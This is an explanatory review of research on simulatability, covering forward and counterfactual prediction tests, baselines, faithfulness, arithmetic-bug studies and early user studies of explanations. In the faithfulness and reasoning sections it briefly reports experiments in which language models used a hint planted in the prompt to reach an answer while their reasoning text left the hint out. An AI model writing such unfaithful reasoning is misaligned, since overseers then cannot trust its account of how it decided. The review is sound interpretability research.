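# Predicting a model's reasoning and predicting its outputs: what each tests, and whether explanations carry over to new cases

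## What does it mean to simulate a model?

To simulate an AI model is to predict its output. For example, a loan officer might read an application and predict whether the bank's software will accept it. Researchers use this as a test of understanding, because someone who can predict a model's outputs over a range of inputs has presumably grasped something of how it works. Someone who can't may still feel that they understand the model, but that feeling is weak evidence that they do. The model being predicted is the *task model*, and whoever makes the prediction is the *predictor*. The predictor was a person in the older studies and is often a second language model in the newer ones. *Simulatability* is how well a predictor can predict the task model's outputs.

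By the mid-2010s, hospitals, lenders and courts were using machine-learning models whose inner workings nobody could follow, and researchers were publishing methods for making such models interpretable without agreeing on what that meant. The simulation test came out of this disagreement. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found several ideas behind the word. One, which he called simulatability, requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A small decision tree meets this requirement, but a very deep tree does not, and neither does a linear model with thousands of inputs, however simple each part may be. Some researchers still use "simulatability" in this strict sense. For instance, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision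 trees so that a reader can take in the whole model and compute its output.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted interpretability to be tested by experiment. They complained that much of the field judged it on the principle that "you'll know it when you see it". In their account, people need explanations because engineers cannot write down everything they want from a system or list every situation in which it might fail. Someone therefore has to look at how the model reaches its outputs, and it should be possible to measure whether an explanation helps them do so. Two of the measurements they proposed are prediction tests, in which a person tries to match the model's output by any method, without having to carry out its calculations. Most later studies use simulatability in this looser sense, which also suits models too large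 for anyone to step through.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggested showing people two explanations and asking them to pick the better one. That test is easier to run, but it measures which explanation people prefer. In a prediction test, people's answers can be checked against the output the model produced. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), a user study in which people predicted whether a classifier would label an item forged or authentic, describes such a task as "a quick window into how well they understood the AI".

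### Forward and counterfactual simulation

A toy classifier classifies people as earning above or below $50,000 a year. It gives two points for a university degree, one for being over 35 and one for working more than 45 hours a week, and outputs "above" at three points or more. The predictor does not know these rules.

In *forward simulation*, the predictor forecasts a model's output on an input without having seen that output. Suppose the input is a 52-year-old man without a degree who works 60 hours a week. The classifier counts two points and outputs "below". A predictor who says "below" is correct even if the man earns $90,000, because the task is to predict the model's output.

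In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version, a person reads an explanation for an input and predicts the model's output on that same input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, objected that this often makes the task trivial, since many explanations show the model's predicted probability or otherwise reveal the output. In their experiment, people first studied explained examples and then predicted the model's outputs on different inputs.

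In *counterfactual simulation*, the predictor sees an input and the model's output, usually with an explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed input. Suppose the classifier's output was "above" for a 41-year-old with a degree who works 38 hours a week, and the changed input is the same person aged 30. The score falls from three points to two, so the output changes to "below". The predictor could work this out from an explanation that gave the points and the threshold, but would have to guess if the explanation only listed age as a factor.

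This test has also changed from the original. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked the person what must change for the model to give a different output. For the 41-year-old, either removing the degree or lowering the age to 35 or less would be enough alone. Hase and Bansal instead had the experimenter make the change and the person predict the result, because collecting and checking everyone's edits does not scale. Later work has mostly followed them, but has counted a much wider range of inputs as a "changed version". In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, for example, Hong and Roth (2026) keep a passage of text the same and change the question about it.

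### What the predictor gets to read

These experiments use a few main kinds of explanation. Feature weights are numbers that measure how far each part of the input pushed the output one way or the other. LIME, a common method for producing them, runs the task model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple linear model to the results. For the 41-year-old, it might give the degree a large weight and age a smaller one. Explanations by example show known cases that the model treats as similar to the current one. Lipton compares them to a doctor citing case studies to support a treatment.

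Language models can also produce explanations in sentences. A *self-explanation* is a model's account of why it gave an answer, written before or after that answer. *Reasoning text*, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Models that routinely write such text are called reasoning models, and *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) notes that it improves their final answers.

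In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) distinguish a model that reasons first, which generates its answer from the question and the reasoning, from a model that explains afterwards, which generates its explanation from the question and the answer. Only reasoning written before the answer can influence it, so this reasoning may be part of how the model produces its output as well as something a person reads to understand that output.

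### Why a score needs a baseline

A predictor can match the income classifier on 90 percent of the test items without understanding it. Suppose the classifier is right about people's incomes 90 percent of the time. An economist who has never heard of the classifier, but who gives the correct income bracket for each person, will also match it 90 percent of the time. Hase and Bansal used real census records with the same $50,000 line, and their neural network was right on 83.49 percent of its test cases, so the correct answers alone would have matched it at that rate.

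Few people know every correct answer, but the problem survives that. On a yes-or-no task, let *p* be the share of items on which the model is right and *a* the share on which the predictor would be right if they just answered for themselves. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*)

When *p* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.8, the agreement is 0.74. This is far better than a coin toss, but it requires no knowledge of the model.

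The usual remedy is to balance the test by choosing items so that the model gets half of them right. Then *p* is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.5 no matter what the predictor knows about the subject. The table compares three imaginary predictors on an ordinary test, where the model gets 90% of the items right, and on a balanced one.

| Predictor | Match on ordinary test | Match on balanced test |
|---|---|---|
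| Knows every correct answer, knows nothing about the model | 90% | 50% |
| Knows every correct answer and foresees half of the model's errors | 95% | 75% |
| Foresees every output | 100% | 100% |

Understanding the model well enough to foresee half of its errors raises a person's score by 5 points on the ordinary test and by 25 on the balanced one. However, the balanced score no longer shows how often the person would predict the model's output correctly in everyday use, where errors are rarer.

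A test also has to block other shortcuts. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of all four combinations (the model outputs "above" and is right, "above" and is wrong, and likewise for "below"), so a person who always said "above" would score 50 percent. In their counterfactual test, the change flipped the output half of the time, so always repeating the original output would also score 50 percent. Not every study balances its test items in this way. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, included items with a mix of correct answers, which guards against giving the same reply throughout, but a predictor can still score by solving the task.

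An uninformed predictor can score above 50 percent even on a well-balanced test, because the formula assumes that the predictor's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and they are often related. A case that misleads the model may mislead the predictor in the same direction. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports this with language models as predictors. On its balanced items, always giving the correct label would score 0.5 on average, but a predictor that had seen only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, it must have matched at least 40 percent of the task model's errors without any information about that model.

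So the experimenter also has to measure what the predictor can do without the explanation. Hong and Roth describe the procedure for counterfactual tests in two phases. In the first, the predictor sees the original input, the task model's answer to it and the changed input, and makes a forecast. In the second, the predictor sees all of this again plus the explanation, and makes another. The difference is the *simulatability gain*:

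simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

A predictor who goes from 62 percent to 70 percent has a gain of 8 percentage points. The first phase leaves out only the explanation, which matters because people learn a lot about a model just from seeing inputs next to outputs. An experiment that compared explained examples with no examples would count that learning as part of the explanations' effect.

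A negative gain means that the explanations misled the predictor. A gain near zero may mean that the explanations were useless or, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out, that accuracy in the first phase was already so high that they could add little. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain still possible.

An explanation can also inflate the gain by simply stating the output, if the predictor must forecast the output on the same input that the explanation is about. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that explanations written by people revealed the answer about 85 percent of the time in one dataset and about 97 percent in another. They did not count this against the explanations, since a good explanation will often imply its conclusion. To correct for it, they sorted the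 items by whether the predictor could name the output from the explanation alone, computed the gain within each group, and averaged the two. A counterfactual test largely avoids this problem because the explanation concerns one input and the forecast another.

### Mental models and faithfulness

A *mental model* is a person's picture of how the task model works, which they use to predict it. The term comes from cognitive psychology, and *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) applies it to AI, where it means roughly a user's understanding of the system. Chen and colleagues define it precisely enough to score, as a function that takes a new input and returns the output the person expects, or "cannot tell". In their example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the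 explanation has given the reader a wrong mental model.

Prediction accuracy is an incomplete measure of how well a person understands a model. It counts wrong predictions but, as *How to Answer Why* (2020) objects, doesn't show which mistake in the person's picture of the model caused them. Also, not everyone needs to make every prediction. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) gives the example of someone buying a self-driving car, who may well need to know whether it will brake for a pedestrian but doesn't need to predict its route.

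*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry about a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the forecast. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out.

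Researchers test faithfulness indirectly because they cannot observe the process inside a large model in a form they could compare directly with a sentence. Some put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning text mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites several experiments in which models frequently used the hint to answer but did not mention it in the text.

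Prediction is another indirect test of faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues argue that reading a faithful explanation of one case should make people better at predicting the model's outputs on similar cases, and they use the improvement to measure faithfulness. The principle is reasonable, but a faithful explanation doesn't always improve predictions. Chen and colleagues observe that a model's raw weights are perfectly faithful by definition but almost no help to a human predictor. An unfaithful explanation can also improve predictions. Suppose an explanation of the income classifier claimed that it uses whether someone has a professional job, when it actually uses whether they have a degree. Most people with professional jobs have degrees, so a predictor who believed the explanation would do well, but would get cases like a carpenter with a doctorate wrong.

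## How does predicting the reasoning differ from predicting the output?

Someone who believes that an income classifier uses people's jobs, when it uses their degrees, will predict most of its outputs correctly but be wrong about its reasoning. To discover the mistake, an experimenter would have to ask that person how the classifier works, or test them on cases where job and degree suggest different incomes, such as a carpenter with a doctorate.

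Some experiments show the predictor the model's reasoning but don't ask them to predict it. These can be mistaken for tests of predicting the reasoning, so the table lists what the predictor sees separately from what they have to predict.

| The predictor sees | Task: predict the output | Task: predict the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and answers | See some of a classifier's past outputs, then predict its output for a new person | See a pupil's wrong answers, then work out what procedure the pupil follows |
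| Inputs, answers and an explanation or reasoning text | Read why a classifier put one person "above", then predict its output for a changed version of that person | Read the start of a reasoning text, then predict the next step |

Hase and Bansal, Chen and colleagues, Hong and Roth, and Mayne and colleagues all show the predictor an explanation and then ask for an output. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanations with the models' reasoning texts, the predictors still had to choose between two possible answers. A text that improves these predictions must contain something useful about the model's answers, but the improvement doesn't show whether the predictors could have said what the model would write next, or which parts of its text affected the answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* instead asks people about the reasoning, by having them pick the earlier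 step that a later step depends on.

### Steps, rules and dependence

"Predicting the reasoning" can mean predicting the steps a model will write, the rule it follows, or the steps its answer depends on. Each needs its own scoring method.

A predictor can be sure of a model's answer and have no idea which steps the model will write to reach it. Suppose a language model has to say when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 95 minutes. The model might get 11:15 by converting 95 minutes to an hour and 35 minutes and adding that to 9:40, or by adding 20 minutes to get to 10:00 and then adding the remaining 75.

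To score a predicted step, someone has to decide whether it means the same as the step the model wrote, since the wording will almost never match. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives* used this kind of judgement to choose test items. It had a language model rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 10, counted ratings of 2 or below as different and 8 or above as equivalent, and set aside the pairs in between. The researchers checked 200 sentences by hand and agreed with the language model on all of them. The same method could score predicted steps, except that the unclear pairs could not be set aside, because a half-right prediction still needs a score. The score would also need a baseline, because a predictor who writes out their own solution to the train problem will match many of the model's steps.

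A rule covers many inputs. For the income classifier, it is the list of points and the threshold. If the experimenter knows the true rule, they can compare the predictor's stated rule with it. If not, they can check whether the stated rule produces the model's answers. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, checked people's accounts of errors in school arithmetic in the second way. They showed 24 trainee teachers sets of four problems with a pupil's wrong answers and asked them to describe what the pupil was doing. A description was fully correct if it explained all the errors, incomplete if it explained only some but no answer contradicted it, and wrong if any answer contradicted it. In the sets where a single rule produced the errors, the trainees found a rule that explained them all in 55 of 168 attempts, and in 75 of 168 after about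 an hour and a half of practice.

This way of scoring has two weaknesses. It checks the rule against answers the trainee has already seen, so a rule can pass and then fail on the next problem. It also can't distinguish between two rules that give the same answers, so it is still partly a test of outputs.

Predicting dependence means predicting which steps affect the answer. Suppose the model writes that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, then adds the hour, then adds the 35 minutes. A predictor claims that the answer depends on the conversion. To test this, the experimenter can delete the conversion, let the model continue from what is left, and see whether it still arrives at 11:15. If it does, the claim is wrong. But the test can miss dependence when two steps contain the same information, because deleting either one alone may change nothing even though the model needs one of them.

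A predictor can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. In the experiments where a model uses a hint in its prompt without mentioning it, someone could predict every sentence of the reasoning text and still not know that the hint decided the answer. Someone who knew that the model always follows such hints could predict its answer without being able to guess any of the text.

### Two wrong ways to subtract

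Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, wanted to identify pupils' mistakes in arithmetic and explain why pupils make them. Many of the pupils were carefully following a procedure that was slightly wrong, although teachers tend to put such mistakes down to carelessness. Brown and Burton called a defect in the procedure a bug, as in a computer program.

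In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) list dozens of subtraction bugs that they found in pupils' work. Two of them show why outputs can be ambiguous. Suppose one pupil, Ana, never borrows and takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column. Another, Ben, adds ten to the top digit when he needs to borrow, but forgets to reduce the next column by one.

| Problem | Correct answer | Ana | Ben |
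|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 36 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 52 − 37 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 52 − 36 | 16 | 24 | 26 |

Ana and Ben both answer 25 to 52 − 37, but they make different mistakes. Ana subtracts the smaller units digit from the larger (7 − 2), while Ben borrows (12 − 7) but doesn't reduce the tens digit. On 52 − 36, the same procedures give 24 for Ana and 26 for Ben. Someone who has seen only Ana's first answer can't tell which of these she will give, but someone who knows her procedure can predict 24. Under Brown and VanLehn's definition, saying that a pupil has a certain bug means predicting both which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers.

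Ana and Ben give the same answer when the problem needs no borrowing, and also when the bottom units digit exceeds the top one by exactly five. If the units digits are random, their answers match for 60 of the 100 possible pairs, so only the other 40 can be used to tell the pupils apart.

This kind of ambiguity can harm students. Brown and colleagues give the example of Max, who answers 253 to 437 − 284 when the correct answer is 153. His teacher tells him that he borrowed and then forgot to take one from the 4. That mistake would produce 253, but Max, like Ana, takes the smaller digit from the larger. He has never borrowed, so the explanation doesn't help him. He doesn't understand what the teacher is talking about and concludes that he must be stupid.

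Knowing the procedure someone follows can also help predict their errors in a different kind of task. One real pupil's teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. Brown and colleagues worked out that when a column needed a carry, he wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit. He did the same in multiplication. For the first column of 68 × 46, he calculated 8 × 6 = 48 and wrote 4. His past addition answers alone would have been little help with this problem, but someone who knew how he carried could have predicted that digit. They could not have predicted the whole answer from this alone, because he also multiplied column by column, as if he were adding.

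### Mimicking a procedure and describing it

In BUGGY, a computer game by Brown and colleagues, players had to predict both a pupil's reasoning and the pupil's answers. The computer simulated a pupil with a bug. Players chose problems for it to solve until they thought they had found the bug. They then described the bug in words and answered five new problems as the pupil would. The program scored the five answers but only stored the descriptions, because no program at the time could interpret them.

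One team started with a pupil who answered 13 to 17 + 5. They decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit back into the same column, so 7 + 5 is 12, 1 + 2 is 3, and the 1 from 17 stays where it is. This rule explained the answers to the similar problems they tried next, but it gives 51 for 21 + 39. The pupil answered 15, because the pupil was adding up all the digits.

A trainee teacher misjudged a pupil's rule for addition because he tried only problems with a single digit at the bottom. The pupil answered 236 to 23 + 6, and the trainee concluded that it wrote the bottom number after the top one. He therefore predicted 812 for 8 + 12. The pupil's rule was actually to attach the single digit to the end of the other number, so it answered 128. The trainee's earlier predictions had been correct because both rules gave the same answers to the problems he had tried.

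People also struggled to put the bugs into words. One trainee wrote "Does not like zero in the bottom" about a pupil who thought that any number minus zero is zero. Brown and colleagues doubted that anyone could solve problems correctly from descriptions like this, and noted that a person may be able to mimic a bug but not explain it. A predictor who scores low on stating the rule may therefore understand it fairly well but be bad at describing procedures.

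### Knowing the procedure without knowing the output

Ana might also know what she means to do on 52 − 36 but write 23 because she miscounted. Brown and VanLehn call this unintended action a slip and distinguish it from a bug. If Ana slips on one problem in ten, even someone who understands her procedure perfectly will mispredict one answer in ten. An experimenter who looks only at the prediction score would blame the predictor for these errors.

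Language models raise the same problem when they choose their words with some randomness. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives* turned the randomness off, so that any change in a step had to come from the deletion, not chance. If a model with the randomness on answers "yes" to a question 60 percent of the time, a predictor who knows this can do no better than say "yes", and will be wrong 40 percent of the time. Mayne and colleagues recorded one output for each input, and a single output cannot show how often the model would have answered differently. One solution is to run the model many times and ask the predictor how often each answer will come up.

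A pupil's errors can change even when the procedure behind them stays the same. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn describes bug migration, in which one bug replaces another within a short time. The website summary *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)* quotes his explanation that the pupil's procedure has a gap and the pupil improvises on reaching it. For example, a pupil who never learned to borrow will get stuck on the units column of 42 − 16. Under Brown and VanLehn's theory, the pupil might then turn the column upside down and answer 34, write a zero in that column and answer 30, or stop working. An observer who sees only the answers might take these for three unrelated mistakes. Knowing about the gap lets the observer predict which problems will cause trouble and list the likely answers, but not which one the pupil will give on a particular day.

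A predictor can understand a model's reasoning well and still get a mediocre score on predicting its outputs. The reverse happens with the person who thinks that the income classifier looks at jobs, who predicts its outputs well but misunderstands its reasoning.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists faced this distinction when they began writing computer programs as models of human thought. A calculator and a careful pupil give the same answers to subtraction problems, but the calculator's circuits don't explain how the pupil subtracts. Researchers needed a way to specify what had to match besides the answers.

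Allen Newell and Herbert Simon compared programs with what people say while they are thinking. *Constraining Functional Architecture* (Pylyshyn, 1984) describes their method, which they published in 1972. They recorded a person talking through a problem and turned the transcript into a graph of what the person knew at each point. They then looked for the smallest set of basic operations that would account for most of the moves from one point to the next. A program built from those operations can be compared with the person at each step as well as on the final answer.

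Newell and Simon warned that the operations must be the right size. If an operation is too large, all of the interesting problem-solving may happen inside it and go unexplained. If the operations are too small, the choice of each one looks arbitrary because the reason for it lies in a larger plan. The same warning applies to scoring predictions of a model's steps. "It will solve the equation" is a safe prediction for almost any algebra problem, so it shows no knowledge of the model, while the exact next word may depend on details that have little to do with the model's approach.

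Pylyshyn calls a program strongly equivalent to a person if it goes through the same basic mental states to reach its answer. Weak equivalence only requires the same outputs for the same inputs. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a post from a University of Southampton course discussion, adds that the match has to be exact at the level of the program but that the hardware doesn't matter, so a brain and a computer could be strongly equivalent.

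Ana and Ben are not even weakly equivalent, since they give different answers to 52 − 36. But Brown and colleagues found two addition bugs that are weakly equivalent. One pupil adds each column without carrying, counts how many carries there should have been, and writes that number at the front of the answer. Another places each carry beside the next digit instead of adding it, so that a carried 1 next to a 3 becomes 13. For 38 + 46, the first pupil gets 74 and puts a 1 in front, while the second writes 4 and then adds 13 and 4. Both answer 174, and according to Brown and colleagues they will always agree, so a teacher could not use their answers to any set of test problems to work out which pupil has which misunderstanding.

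Evidence other than answers might show whether a program solves problems the same way a person does. Dawson's *What Is Cognitive Psychology* (2022) discusses three kinds of evidence for this "strong equivalence": relative complexity, errors and intermediate states. Relative complexity means which problems are harder for the person and for the program, and it is commonly measured by reaction time. Ben has to borrow on 52 − 36 but not on 58 − 36, so 52 − 36 should take him longer. Ana never borrows, so the two problems should take her about the same time. Evidence of intermediate states comes from what people say as they think aloud, or from recordings of their hands and eyes as they work.

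Pylyshyn cautions that people leave out steps when they speak their thoughts, so a step missing from the transcript may still have happened. They may also make up a sensible-sounding account afterwards. Researchers now have the same two worries about a language model's reasoning text.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that processing times, verbal reports and the other usual evidence cannot decide between competing computational models of thought unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a type of brain state, so researchers would have to study the brain as well as the procedure. If this is right about people, outputs and written steps may not be enough to identify a language model's procedure either. But experimenters have far more access to a language model than to a person. They can delete one sentence of its reasoning, keep everything else the same, and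 run it again.

### Is predicting the output enough?

If someone could predict a model's outputs on every sort of input, it is hard to say what they would still not understand about the model. A claim about its reasoning that makes no difference to its output on any input has no consequences for someone who only wants to use the model. Hase and Bansal take roughly this view when they say that a person who can predict a model's outputs on new inputs shows signs of understanding why it produces them.

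When the problems are varied enough, a test of outputs is also an indirect test of the reasoning. Research on subtraction gives this view some support. Pylyshyn points out that Brown and his colleagues inferred very detailed procedures from pupils' errors alone, without timing the pupils or asking them to think aloud. Ten two-digit problems with random units digits would distinguish Ana from Ben more than 99 percent of the time.

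Inferring a child's procedure from their answers often fails in practice. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that computer programs for diagnosing subtraction errors could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Some of these children may have been making slips or switching between faulty procedures, and in other cases the program may not have included the child's faulty procedure, so the failures don't prove that the answers lacked the necessary information.

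Rare inputs are a more serious problem. Brown and VanLehn list a bug that appears only when a pupil has borrowed from a 1 and turned it into a 0. If the pupil then has to subtract a digit from that 0, they copy down the bottom digit, which gives 436 for 512 − 136 instead of 376. Consider three-digit problems with random tens and units digits, where the top number has the larger hundreds digit. For the bug to appear, the top tens digit must be 1 (a chance of 1 in 10), the units column must need a borrow (45 in 100), and the bottom tens digit must not be 0 (9 in 10), so the bug appears in about 4 percent of problems. A predictor who thinks the pupil subtracts correctly will be right about 96 percent of the time, and a test of 20 problems has a 44 percent chance of missing the bug entirely.

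Output prediction would work here if the test included more problems that involve borrowing from 1, but the experimenter would have to suspect something about the pupil's procedure before thinking to add them. With subtraction, they could at least try every combination of digits. A language model accepts text of almost any length, so no test can cover more than a tiny part of what it might receive, and the untested inputs may include some where an error would be serious.

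A predictor can be perfectly accurate without understanding the model. A second copy of the task model, run without randomness, would predict every output of the first. A person who consulted the copy would get every answer right but learn nothing about how the model works. This matters when the predictor is itself a language model, since it may predict well because it is similar to the task model rather than because it learned anything from an explanation.

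Whether output prediction is enough also depends on what the person wants to do. A loan officer deciding whether to rely on the bank's software needs to know what it will output for the kinds of applicants the bank gets. An engineer who wants to correct the software needs to know how it produces those outputs, because different faults can produce the same outputs but need different fixes, just as the pupils with the two addition bugs gave identical answers but needed different lessons.

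Experimenters can learn more about the reasoning from an output test if they choose the inputs carefully. Brown and colleagues recommend that a teacher always think of at least two possible bugs and then set a problem on which they would produce different answers. For example, Ana and Ben would give different answers to 52 − 36 but the same answer to 52 − 37.

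## What did the first studies of people predicting model outputs find?

Between 2018 and 2022, several research groups tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs. The explanations often made no measurable difference, though they clearly helped in a few cases. The models were small classifiers and programs that answer questions about images. None of them wrote out its reasoning, so the results may not apply to today's language models, which do. More recent studies, such as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, have run similar tests on language models' self-explanations.

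### Practice helped more than explanations

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a model, which they called Vicki, that answers questions about pictures. It chose each answer from a list of 1,000. When asked the colour of the grass in a picture with no grass, it gave the picture's main colour. In many cases its answer depended only on the first few words of the question. Someone who noticed these quirks could predict some of its mistakes.

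The researchers recruited 280 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", paired with 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some people predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others tried to pick its exact answer. During practice, some groups also found out what Vicki had done after each prediction.

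Feedback made people much better at predicting Vicki's behavior. Without it, they correctly predicted whether Vicki would succeed or fail 62.66 percent of the time, hardly better than the 58.29 percent they would have scored by always saying "correct". People with feedback scored about 13 points higher. On the harder task of picking Vicki's exact answer, feedback raised accuracy from 21.27 to 51.11 percent. Always choosing Vicki's most common answer to each question would have scored 31.43 percent, so people with feedback had learned more than which answers were most common.

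Chandrasekaran and colleagues then added three kinds of explanation. The first was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers. The second was a pair of attention maps, which mark the parts of the image and the words of the question that the model gave most weight. The third was a heat map, made with a method called Grad-CAM, of the image regions that most influenced the answer. None made a statistically significant difference, whether people saw them during practice, the test or both.

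Hase and Bansal later criticised this study and others for showing people explanations of the same items they had to predict. That flaw can't account for the result, because explanations that gave away the answers would have raised scores, and scores didn't rise.

### Isolating the effect of the explanation

Hase and Bansal wanted to measure what an explanation adds for someone who has already seen examples of the model's outputs. Their forward simulation test had four phases:

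1. The participant studies 16 inputs with their correct labels and the model's outputs.
2. The participant predicts the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The participant studies the original 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the outputs for the inputs from phase 2 a second time.

The gain is accuracy in phase 4 minus accuracy in phase 2. In the counterfactual test, participants made predictions on the same changed inputs twice and saw the explanations only the second time. Both times, they also saw the correct label for the original input.

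Hase and Bansal's participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three and tested ten others a second time with new data and a new kind of explanation, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The task models were two small neural networks. One classified movie review excerpts as positive or negative, and the other classified people's incomes from census records.

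Each test used one of five explanation methods. LIME gave weights to five words or facts about the person. Anchor gave a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, and inputs that fit the rule were very likely to get the same output. The prototype method showed a known case that the model treated as similar. The decision boundary method changed the input one step at a time until the output flipped. The composite method combined the other four.

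The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations. The figure after ± shows the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The first two result columns and the last two divide the same responses in different ways.

| Method | Movie reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
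| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

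Only the two results in bold, LIME on census records and prototypes in the counterfactual test, are statistically significant. If none of the explanations had any effect, we would still expect about one of the 20 comparisons to reach significance by chance. Only estimates of roughly 9 points or more could reach significance in a study this small, so the two significant estimates are probably larger than the true effects. The prototype method also can't be added to an existing model. Hase and Bansal had to build a separate model that classifies inputs by comparing them with prototypes, so the result doesn't show that prototypes would help people predict an ordinary neural network.

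The explanations seem to have helped more in the counterfactual test, where all five estimates are positive and average about 6 points, than in the forward test, where the estimates average close to zero. One likely reason is that participants in the forward test had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, which some said was difficult. In the counterfactual test, they could look at the explanation while predicting, and it was for a very similar input.

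Even then, an explanation might not cover the change. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The changed version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the output flipped to negative. Anchor attributed the original output to the word "bittersweet", so its explanation didn't cover sentences without that word. LIME gave all three replaced words tiny weights, so a participant who trusted it would have expected no change. After seeing explanations, people made only 7 correct predictions out of 13 on this item.

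### People's ratings of explanations

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. Many evaluations of explanations rely on this kind of judgement. On the census records, people gave the composite explanations an average of 5.1, second only to LIME. But those explanations raised accuracy by 0.3 points.

Hase and Bansal checked this more directly by comparing each participant's rating with whether their prediction was correct on individual items in the counterfactual test. They found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For movie reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for census records was almost the same. A useful relationship is still possible, because at the upper end of these ranges an explanation rated 6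 would go with accuracy about 20 points higher than one rated 2. Hase and Bansal noted that they had not shown that ratings are unrelated to usefulness. But people liking an explanation is not enough reason to assume that it helps them predict a model, and Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) also warn against relying on subjective measures in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*.

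### Letting people experiment on the model

Hase and Bansal's participants could learn only so much about the model from 16 fixed examples. They could not choose their own inputs to test what they suspected about it. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues gave people that option in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021).

Their models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, and the other was BERT, an early language model that the researchers trained for this task. Both were nearly 90 percent accurate. People are only about 60 percent accurate, so they have few strong opinions of their own to confuse with the model's output.

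For each review, participants first guessed the model's output. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence, without changing what the review said about the stay. The model's output and confidence updated as they typed. During practice, most groups also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the model's output, and these updated too. A test review without highlights followed every two practice reviews, so participants didn't have to remember what they had learned for long. Each of the 173 participants saw the model's output for about 225 different texts over the 30 reviews.

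Participants' predictions were still poor. For the linear model, participants without explanations were right 53.1 percent of the time, and those who saw its word weights were right 54.5 percent of the time. For BERT, participants without explanations were right 57.1 percent of the time, and those with explanations were right between 55.7 and 60.5 percent of the time, depending on the kind of explanation. None of these differences was statistically significant.

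Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than the earlier ones, because people had much more access to the model and because researchers usually regard linear models as easy to understand. It is also more precise, since the confidence intervals rule out gains of more than about 9 points for any of the explanations. However, the scores include guesses from early in the practice phase, when participants had seen few or no explanations, so they may understate what people knew by the end.

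People paid attention to the highlights. In about half of the reviews, the first word they deleted or replaced was among the 20 percent that the explanation marked as most important. A linear model is also harder to predict than it sounds, because each new review contains words whose weights the participant has never seen, and the output depends on the sum of all the words' weights.

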